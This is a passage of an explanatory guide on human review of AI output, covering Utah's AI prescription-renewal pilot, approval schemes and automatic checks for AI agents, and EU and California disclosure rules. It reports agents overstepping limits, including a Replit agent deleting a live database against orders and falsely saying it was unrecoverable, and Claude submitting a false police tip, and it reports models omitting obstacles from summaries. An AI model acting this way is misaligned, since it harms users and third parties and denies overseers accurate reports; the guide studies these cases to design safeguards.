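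Sampling is useful for discovering that the system has got worse, but it protects very few individual patients. If the clinic checks 5% of replies after sending them, and the checker catches a third of the errors in that sample, it notices one error in 60. On average, 59 wrong replies will have gone out unnoticed before it finds one. Checking 5% of replies costs the clinic only about 20 cents per reply sent, so there seems little reason to stop checking clinical advice entirely. For appointment reminders, stopping entirely is reasonable.

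### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI system made by Doctronic. The patient pays $4, proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, symptoms and other medicines. The system either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose. Utah waived the rules that would have prevented these automated renewals, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

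The official terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The terms set out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

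Only phase one is prior review. From phase two on, the patient may be taking the tablets before a doctor sees the case.

If the doctors find no errors in 250 cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 3.6% if they catch only a third of errors. The agreement also covers 192 medicines, so 250 patients provide an average of little more than one case for each. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both describe the threshold as 250 for each group of medicines. That would be considerably safer and, with the agreement's nine classes of medicines, would mean 2,250 reviews. However, the signed text refers only to the first 250 patients processed through the system.

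The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often its doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't set the level of agreement needed to move on. Utah was stricter with a second company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements, which is compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of more than 3.5%. Even so, Legion can fail the test, and it knows the pass mark in advance.

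#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors, who work for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

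Doctronic publicises the 97%, which counts a renewal as a problem only if both doctors object. This weakens the check, because if each doctor independently catches a third of the bad renewals, both will object to only one in nine. The 91% is the better figure, though neither would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion. The other 9% isn't an error rate, since some of those were probably good renewals that a careful doctor wanted to double-check. Agreement is also just an approval rate, so the 91% may include renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

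The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have deteriorated and she doesn't know it, neither the AI nor the doctor will find out from her answers, and they will agree.

About three months into the pilot, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that disagreements between the AI and the doctors carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. It also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Later figures, which Nonalgorithmic takes from the Utah radio station KUER, show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. Even if every harm had come to light, 600 renewals without harm would be compatible with a harm rate of one in 200.

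#### The objections and the state's replies

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises Utah on the regulation of doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

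The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before its launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. These are good reasons not to suspend phase one, but they don't address the board's objection to phases two and three, in which the AI would renew prescriptions before any doctor had looked at them.

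The state's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a better reply in May. It points out that covering doctors often work through a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests, and that pharmacists in most states can already extend some prescriptions using only the pharmacy's records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and patients who run out of medicine also come to harm. So the board was comparing the AI with a reassessment that many patients don't get.

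But the memorandum also concedes that a patient's recent history matters most in long-term illness. The AI has a record of the medicines pharmacies have dispensed and whatever the patient tells it, but it doesn't normally have her blood test results or blood pressure readings. The state considered requiring access to the full medical record but instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share it, partly because a strict rule would exclude people who have no regular doctor.

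The state relied heavily on the choice of medicines to justify this. The pilot excludes controlled drugs, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum also proposes requiring up-to-date laboratory results for three anti-clotting drugs on the list (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. It also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and requiring patients on long-term prednisone to see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that. These changes are sensible, but they suggest the original list was less cautious than the state believed.

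In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe to use on its own. It warned of automation bias and asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence before the state reduces review, including evidence on whether the AI misses clinically significant problems.

The college is right about agreement rates, and Utah could collect much of the missing evidence without leaving phase one. It could plant unsuitable renewals in the doctors' queue and have outside doctors re-examine a sample of approved cases using the full medical record. The state has started an independent review and hasn't rushed, since the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that in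 October the state approved three more health care pilots that could eventually run without human review. It brought in outside evaluators at the same time, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The results published so far would not justify moving Doctronic to phase three.

### When to bring review back

Evidence that an AI system is safe applies to the system the reviewers tested and the patients it served at the time. After the five-month results, one of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it had been too cautious. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would approve renewals that the old one passed to a doctor. The 91% figure provides no evidence about those renewals, so their count of clean cases should start from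 zero.

The clinic should decide in advance which events will require it to resume prior review, because a manager who has just saved the cost of two doctors' salaries by ending it will find reasons to delay resuming it.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or changed instructions or settings | Run old messages through both versions and have doctors examine the differences. Review every clinical reply until the new version has enough clean cases |
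| A new group of patients, a new language or a new medicine | Prior review for that group, language or medicine only |
| Complaints or pharmacists' queries above a set number | Prior review of that type of message until someone finds the cause |
| One grave error | Stop sending that type of reply automatically the same day |
| A fall in the detection rate on seeded errors | Treat recent clean samples as unproven, and reduce the checkers' workload |
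| New medical guidance or a new record system | Prior review of the replies it affects |

Providers sometimes update a model without telling the businesses that use it, so the clinic needs a contract that guarantees notice or lets it stay on a fixed version.

The number of complaints that triggers a review should allow for chance. If the clinic normally gets four complaints a month about AI replies, it will get seven or more in about one month in nine even when nothing has changed. It will get ten or more by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred, so ten is a reasonable trigger. Patients complain only about errors they notice, so a quiet month is weak evidence that the doses were right.

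These triggers work only if somebody is available to do the review. If the clinic sends 1,000 clinical replies a week, restoring prior review at two minutes per reply takes about 33 hours of doctors' time a week. A clinic that has given those hours to other work needs a plan for getting them back at short notice, or it must be willing to switch the system off.

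## Approving the actions of AI agents

Under prior review, a drafted reply is a single text that has no effect until the doctor approves it. An agent, however, performs a series of actions, and some take effect before it has finished. Suppose the practice manager asks the clinic's agent to buy five home blood pressure monitors for no more than $300 in total, and to email the five patients waiting for one. By the time the agent reports that it has finished, it has spent the money and the patients have read their emails.

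Mistakes are also more likely in longer chains. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 33-step task without a mistake only about 72% of the time (0.99³³). Agents repair some of their own mistakes, so the real figure may be higher. But an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong type of monitor, can spoil every later step.

The manager will probably read the agent's summary instead of all 33 steps, and the summary may omit what she most needs to know. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. If the clinic's agent couldn't find the monitor the doctors recommend and bought a different one, "I ordered five monitors"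 would be true but would leave out the substitution.

### Which actions need a person's confirmation

By default, a person should confirm payments, deletions, messages to people outside the organisation, and anything that commits someone legally or medically, such as accepting a contract or requesting a prescription. These actions are often hard to reverse, and many affect people who never chose to deal with the agent. Reading a web page or drafting an email without sending it carries much less risk.

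The default needs exceptions, because without them the clinic's staff would again have to approve appointment reminders. The agent can, without asking, send reminders whose wording a person has already approved and delete its own temporary files if the clinic can recover them.

A request doesn't authorise everything an agent might do to fulfil it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. An instruction to cancel Mr Khan's appointment carries the same risk if the clinic has two patients called Khan.

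### Approving each step or the whole plan

The agent takes 33 actions to order the monitors and email the five patients. It first reads the waiting list, views eight product pages, fills a basket, enters the delivery details, pays, and reads the order confirmation. Then, for each patient, it looks up an email address, writes a message, sends it, and notes the collection date on the waiting list.

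| Scheme | What the manager approves | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | All 33 | 33 |
| Every action that changes something | Basket, delivery details, payment, and the drafting, sending and noting for each patient | 18 |
| Payments and outside messages | The payment and each email | 6 |
| The same, grouped | The payment, then all five emails on one screen | 2 |
| Plan only | The plan, before the agent starts | 1 |
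| Plan, then grouped approvals | The plan, the payment and the emails | 3 |
| Automatic limits only | Nothing, unless a limit stops the agent | 0 |

If the agent does twenty such tasks a day, the first scheme produces 660 prompts and the grouped scheme 40.

A plan is easier to judge than a single step because the manager can see what the steps are for. But she approves it before the final price and delivery date are known, so she can't check them. The agent may also depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan is a good way to settle the aim and limits of a long task, but it shouldn't replace confirming the payment.

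Two prompts are enough for the monitors. The manager's request already contains the plan, and she can approve the emails together because they all have the same text. But she needs to check the recipients, since an email to the wrong address would reveal that a patient has a blood pressure problem. A doctor would have to approve any email that also told a patient to change his tablets.

### What the prompt has to show

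If the prompt reads "Allow the agent to complete the purchase?", the manager has nothing to check. A better prompt would read: "Pay Northside Medical $289.50 for five upper-arm monitors, as a one-off payment on the clinic card. Returns are accepted for 30 days. This is not the model you asked for." Before approving the emails, she needs to see the addresses, the full text and any attachments. Before approving a deletion, she needs to know which records will be deleted, how many, and whether a backup exists.

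These facts should come from the software that will carry out the action, because the agent's own description may repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic follows a similar principle in the automatic checker for its coding agent, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because those could lead it to a bad decision.

An approval should cover only what the manager saw. If the price rises before the agent pays, the agent has to ask her again and wait until she answers.

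### What people do when an agent asks permission

Most public data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in an early account that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Neither figure shows how well users were checking, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

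Anthropic also ran what amounts to a seeded-error test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Under the 33-prompt scheme, the clinic's manager would reach her fiftieth prompt during her second order.

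The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own money or patients. The decline may also partly reflect that people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Still, 13.6% is well below the one third of errors that doctors caught in AI-drafted replies.

Even such poor checking can be worthwhile if it is limited to actions where mistakes are expensive. Suppose 1% of the agent's purchases are seriously wrong and each mistake costs $300. A manager on $36 an hour who spends ten seconds on the payment prompt costs the clinic 10 cents. If she catches 13.6% of the mistakes, the prompt prevents an average loss of 41 cents per purchase, and if she catches 5%, it prevents 15 cents. A prompt before the agent opens a product page would prevent almost no loss.

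People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some of them must reject plans because they want the job done another way, so 39% isn't the rate at which users detect problems, but it suggests that people read plans before answering.

#### How approval changes with experience

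In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News. This rose to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. That can work for code on a test machine, but users can't interrupt a payment that the agent has already made.

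The rise in automatic approval isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's repost of the study, notes that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. Whatever the reason, Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If designers ask for too many approvals, users may switch off the prompts altogether.

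#### Letting software approve instead

Anthropic responded by having software do most of the approving. In August 2026, it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A second AI model checks actions that could do damage, blocks the risky ones and lets the others through. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, whose users include many people who have never written code.

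In the test with the dangerous commands, this automatic check stopped 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Having a tired person review what a good automatic check lets through therefore adds very little. Nobody has tested whether a person who sees two prompts per task, instead of dozens, would add more.

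Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it run for longer, so its own tests deserve some caution. In an earlier test with less favourable results, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%). The company also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But it examined only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

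A clinic has another reason not to rely on auto mode's check, which looks for destructive or unauthorised actions. Sending a wrong dose at the manager's request is neither. Anthropic's usage policy also applies to everything an agent does, so a qualified person must still review medical advice to a patient, even if auto mode would let the agent send it.

### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

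*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. The user has to pursue her own goal while judging each step, remembering the plan and foreseeing what might go wrong, and the agent produces material faster than she can read it, so she starts to approve by habit. Because she no longer does the task herself, she also loses track of what is going on and, over time, loses some of the skill she would need to step in.

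Companies often train and evaluate AI models using people's reactions. If a tired user's quick approval of an agent's action counts as success, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next user even less likely to look closely.

The evidence is better for the first part of this argument than for the rest. Anthropic's testers caught less as the prompts mounted up, but that was a loss of attention within one session. For the separate claim that people lose skill over years, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and accounts by developers. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

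Their remedies are partly for developers, who can:

- define in advance what the agent may do alone
- group related actions into one review
- have software check whatever needs no judgement
- ask the reviewer at important moments what assumption her approval rests on

Employers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They can also assign approvals to someone who doesn't gain from granting them. A small clinic can hardly do that for a $300 order, but doing so would be sensible for a $30,000 one. To see whether oversight is failing, an employer can plant errors, or check whether reviewers are spending less time on each decision while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

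They consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions is much more demanding than judging search results. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

They argue that better explanations and logs help but don't solve the problem, because a tired person doesn't read them closely and may trust the agent more just because an explanation is there. Better screens also can't make up for a shift that is too long.

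The third objection is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules still require oversight, and that training AI on people's preferences can't fix the problem if they prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't settle what share of actions people should approve. The paper treats automatic checks as a supplement to human review, but on Anthropic's figures, software should make most of the routine decisions and leave people a few important ones. That fits the proposal to save reviewers' attention for decisions that need judgement. It wouldn't preserve their skills, though, so the clinic would still need its staff to place some orders themselves.

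### Limits that work without a person

Some safeguards don't depend on anybody's attention.

| Limit | At the clinic | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The agent pays with a card that the bank blocks above $300 a day | A bad purchase for $290 |
| Restricted account | It can open the waiting list but not medical records, and can email only patients on the list | The wrong message to a patient on the list |
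| Undo | Emails wait ten minutes before they leave, and deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days | A mistake that nobody notices in time |
| Test environment | New versions practise on a copy of the booking system with invented patients | Problems that appear only with real suppliers |

Something other than the agent has to enforce these limits. If the $300 limit exists only in the agent's instructions, a model that misreads them can spend more. The agent also shouldn't choose its own level of access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check caught the mismatch.

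#### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him that he couldn't restore the data, though he later did.

An account restricted to a test copy of the database would have stopped the agent from deleting the live records, even if it ignored Lemkin's instruction to make no further changes. After the incident, Replit's chief executive announced a separation of this kind between test and live databases. A compulsory approval request before any deletion might also have worked, since Lemkin had already refused further changes, but he would have had to notice it among all the other requests. The backup limited the damage once he stopped relying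 on what the agent had told him about it.

#### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October. They found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

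Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair, but in this case the minimal impact was partly luck, because a spam filter kept the tip from detectives. Anthropic's logs recorded the tip but did not prevent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found the tip in its logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it.

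A test environment that used copies of web pages, or blocked the model from submitting anything to real ones, would have stopped the tip. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Requiring a person to approve each form would have worked only if someone had been there to do it, and large automated tests often run unattended.

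Novaknown also reports that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive. This instruction was too vague to help, because a false tip doesn't delete or break anything, although it can waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family. A more precise instruction might not have been enough either. Fortune mentions a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

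### Equipment that can injure people

There may be no time to ask for approval when an AI agent controls a machine, so Anthropic has separate rules for equipment that acts on Claude's output without a person's approval and could injure someone. The rules cover vehicles and drones in shared spaces, machinery that can strike or crush, hazardous energy and materials, devices that act on the body, safety systems such as alarms and locks, and industrial processes.

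The rules require that a qualified person be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must enforce any limits on things like speed, force, temperature or dose.

Independent limits matter most when harm can happen faster than a person can react. If a supervisor takes one second to reach the stop button, a robot arm moving at two metres a second travels two metres before it is pressed. If the arm's controller caps its speed at a quarter of a metre a second, it travels at most 25 centimetres, regardless of the model's output.

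The rules don't apply to household devices that stay within the manufacturer's limits and can cause nothing worse than discomfort, or to software that only monitors equipment. They also don't apply if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment carries them out.

Two of Anthropic's rules seem to cover a device that adjusts a patient's medicine. One requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations first, including dose changes. The other covers physical actions, including drug adjustment, and requires only that a qualified person be able to stop the machine. Applying the first rule would prohibit an insulin pump that adjusts itself every few minutes. The second is probably the one intended to apply, because it names drug adjustment explicitly and covers only cases where no person approves the output. Even so, a company building such a pump should get Anthropic's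 answer in writing, and it must also comply with medical device law.

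## Deciding when a label is owed and what it must say

The clinic has decided which replies a doctor reads and which of its agent's actions need approval. It also has to decide what to tell patients, which depends on where they live, whose AI model the clinic uses and, in several cases, whether somebody reviewed the output.

In the EU, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike the Act's high-risk rules, it covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. It contains four duties:

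| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identity notice | Provider | The system interacts directly with people |
| Machine-readable mark | Provider | The system generates or alters text, images, audio or video |
| Notice that a system is reading emotions or sorting people by their biometric data | Deployer | People are exposed to such a system |
| Content label | Deployer | Deepfakes, and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest |

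The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties with dozens of examples. They aren't binding, but they are meant to guide the authorities that enforce the Act. Those authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, so a clinic with an annual turnover of €4 million can be fined at most €120,000.

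Most clinics buy their software, so the software company must provide the identity notice and the mark. But a clinic is the provider, and takes on those duties, if it builds its own chatbot and runs it under its own name, or if it retrains a bought system and puts its own name on it.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

A provider must design its system so that people know, no later than the start of the interaction, that they aren't dealing with a human. If the clinic's software sends a reply by itself, the patient must get a notice saying so. The Commission requires no notice if a doctor has properly reviewed the reply and sends it herself, because the patient is then corresponding with her.

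A human's ability to step in doesn't by itself remove the duty. Suppose the clinic uses the ten-minute timer described earlier, which releases a draft unless the doctor stops it. Every reply sent because the time ran out needs a notice.

A provider can also leave out the notice if it is obvious that the system is AI, but the Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience. The doctor's drafting tool qualifies because only trained professionals use it, but the patients' chat window doesn't because anyone can use it, including children and people who have never knowingly used AI.

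Some common disclosures aren't enough on their own. A sentence in the terms and conditions fails because few people read them. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is ambiguous, since clinics also employ human assistants. "Services on this website use AI" doesn't identify which service, and "this system uses LLMs" describes the technology but doesn't make clear to the patient that no person is answering.

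An agent must disclose that it is AI and who it is acting for. When the clinic's agent emails a supplier about a late delivery, the message could open with "I am an AI system writing on behalf of Hill Street Clinic." Providers can't predict everyone an agent will contact, so the Commission expects them to build in this disclosure wherever the agent is reasonably likely to reach a person.

### Marks that software can read

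Providers must mark what their systems generate and give people a way to detect the marks. Providers of systems already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The duty doesn't cover standard editing. Software that corrects grammar, translates a text or transcribes a conversation needn't mark the result, but software that summarises a text or rewrites it in a different style must. Human review doesn't change whether the software must mark its output.

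The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in June. Signing it is voluntary, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The Commission's list had 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission expects it to compare its own measures with the Code's.

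Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, ask for two layers of marking because no single technique is yet good enough:

- **Signed metadata.** The file carries a record that AI made or altered it, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. Anyone with standard software can read it, but it is easy to lose.
- **An invisible watermark.** The provider builds a pattern into the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. It is harder to remove than metadata, but reading it usually takes the provider's own detector.

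Text in a PDF or a Word file can carry both. Text in a chat window or a plain message can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs neither. (A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 of them make roughly 150 words.)

The reason for the threshold is statistical. A text watermark slightly influences which words the model picks. In one simple design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into two halves at every step, and the model favours one half. Readers don't notice, but software with the key can count the favoured tokens, which make up about 50% of ordinary text.

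Suppose 60% of the tokens in marked text are favoured ones. A 200-token passage would then contain about 120 favoured tokens, and unmarked text of that length reaches that number by chance only about once in 350 times. A 50-token passage would contain about 30, which unmarked text reaches about once in ten times. A detector that flagged 50-token messages with 30 or more favoured tokens would wrongly flag about a tenth of those that people wrote themselves.

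*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's watermark for Claude gives only a likelihood that Claude was involved, and that it adds no hidden characters and doesn't identify the user or the conversation.

Signatories must offer their detection tools free of charge, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is expensive to run. They may also restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading. A patient who receives a 300-word reply may therefore have no way to check whether a machine wrote it, and a 90-word reply may have no detectable mark at all.

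### Labels that people can see

A deployer must visibly or audibly label deepfakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The Commission's reading of the term covers depictions of people who don't exist but plausibly could. If the clinic makes a lifelike video of an invented doctor demonstrating an inhaler, it should label the video. A talking cartoon inhaler needs no label. A lighter rule applies to work that is obviously artistic or satirical, which can carry the label in its credits, for example. Material that also informs people doesn't qualify for the lighter rule.

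Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Public health counts, and the Commission's examples include an article on a lifestyle website comparing the effects of diets on a disease. A leaflet about blood pressure tablets on the clinic's website would very probably count too. For text, the publication date determines whether the rule applies, so it covers a leaflet that the AI wrote in July 2026 and the clinic published in September.

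The EU may require a label on a general leaflet about the tablets but not on a message advising one patient to stop taking his, because private correspondence isn't published text. If software sent him the message, he should at least have been told that he was dealing with AI. If a doctor sent it, Article 50 doesn't entitle the patient to learn that AI wrote it.

### When review replaces the label

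The EU waives the label on public-interest text if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, quick approval without engaging with the content, automated checks and an editorial policy that nobody applies are not enough. For example, a research centre that puts an AI-altered blog post through internal peer review qualifies for the waiver, but a publisher does not if a second AI checks its AI-written articles and an editor only glances at the grammar.

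The person, office or organisation with editorial responsibility must bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. Its name and contact details should be easy for readers to find.

The waiver also lapses if AI changes the substance after the reviewer has signed off. Suppose a doctor approves the leaflet at 600 words, and the receptionist then asks the AI to cut it to 300. The AI might drop the warning about standing up too quickly, so the clinic must either have a doctor review the short version or label it. The clinic also shouldn't rely on the approval of the English text to cover a Polish translation, because the Commission's example of an AI-assisted translation that qualifies is one that a person has reviewed.

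A publisher that signs the Code but isn't a media company must have a written policy that names the responsible person and describes the staff and procedures for review. It needn't record each review, which keeps the paperwork down. The clinic should keep a log anyway, because without one an inspector may find no evidence that anyone read a particular leaflet, however good the policy is.

#### California's rule for clinics

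California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers the private messages that Article 50's text label leaves out. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to a patient about the patient's health, the message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The statute exempts messages about appointments, bills and other administrative matters, and any message that a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed", but it doesn't define "reviewed".

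#### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic requires businesses both to have a qualified person review each high-risk recommendation and to disclose the use of AI. The business must clearly tell the person who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision that AI was used to produce it. The notice doesn't have to name Claude.

Anthropic's waiver for wholly favourable decisions covers only the review. On the plain wording, someone whose insurance claim is paid still gets the notice.

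| | Review but no notice | Notice but no review |
|---|---|---|
| EU, text on matters of public interest | Allowed if someone holds editorial responsibility | Allowed |
| AB 3030, messages about a patient's health | Allowed if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message | Allowed, with instructions for reaching a human |
| Anthropic, high-risk recommendations | Not allowed | Only for the four kinds of wholly favourable decision |

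It is less clear whether co-created advice needs a notice, because Anthropic exempts internal drafting. If the AI's draft told the patient to stop his tablets and the doctor changed this to halving the dose, the clinic could argue that the advice was hers and needs no notice. But she would then have to decide dozens of times a day whether she had edited a message enough to leave the notice off. It is simpler to put a notice on every reply that began as an AI draft.

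### Should review cancel the notice?

The first argument for waiving the label on a reviewed message is that the reviewer takes responsibility for it. A doctor who has checked a message vouches for its content just as she would if a nurse had drafted it, and clinics don't usually tell patients which nurse drafted a message. A label could even mislead the patient into thinking that nobody had checked the message. And if nearly every text carries a label, people stop noticing labels, including those on texts that nobody reviewed.

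The waiver may also encourage review, because a publisher that dislikes the label can avoid it by having someone read the text. But this works only if real review is the cheapest way to avoid the label. On the clinic's earlier figures, a two-minute review costs $4, while pressing "approve" after two seconds costs about 7 cents and may produce much the same log. A clinic that skips the reading violates AB 3030, but it is unlikely to get caught unless someone checks how long its doctors spend on each message.

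Even honest review is a weak substitute for telling the patient, since doctors in a simulation missed two thirds of the errors in AI drafts. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 AI-drafted clinical replies are wrong. Review without a notice would let about 13 of them through to patients who don't know that AI wrote them, while a notice without review would let all 20 through. To do as well as the doctors, patients would have to catch seven of the 20, which seems unlikely for mistakes about doses. If a clinic could have only one safeguard, review would therefore be the better choice, but a notice is so easy to add that there is little reason not to use both.

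Patients may also have reasons unrelated to errors for wanting to know whether software drafted a message. A man who reads "I understand how worrying this must be" may care whether his doctor wrote it. He may want to know that software has read his medical record, or he may decide to raise a delicate matter in person. These concerns remain even if a doctor reviews the message thoroughly.

The main argument against always requiring a notice is that it could make patients distrust good advice. Careful wording could reduce this problem: "AI helped draft this message. Dr Lewis checked it against your record." The patient learns both facts, and careless approval becomes riskier for Dr Lewis because her name is attached to a specific claim.

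On balance, the EU's waiver is reasonable for published text. A leaflet has many readers, who can complain to a publicly identified publisher, and it doesn't advise anyone in particular. Private advice in high-risk uses has one reader, who usually can't judge it, so requiring both review and notice, as Anthropic does, suits it better than requiring either one, as California does. The EU already takes a similar approach to decisions. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems that make or help make decisions about people must inform those people, even if a human has the final say. For uses such as recruitment and credit, this duty starts on 2 December 2027.

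### Wording and placement

Article 50 requires information to be clear, distinguishable and available no later than when a person first encounters the system or the content. This applies to each person separately, so if a patient's daughter opens his leaflet a month after he did, she must see the label too.

AB 3030 is more specific about where the notice goes:

| Medium | Placement under AB 3030 |
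|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the beginning of each one |
| Continuous online chat | Prominently throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

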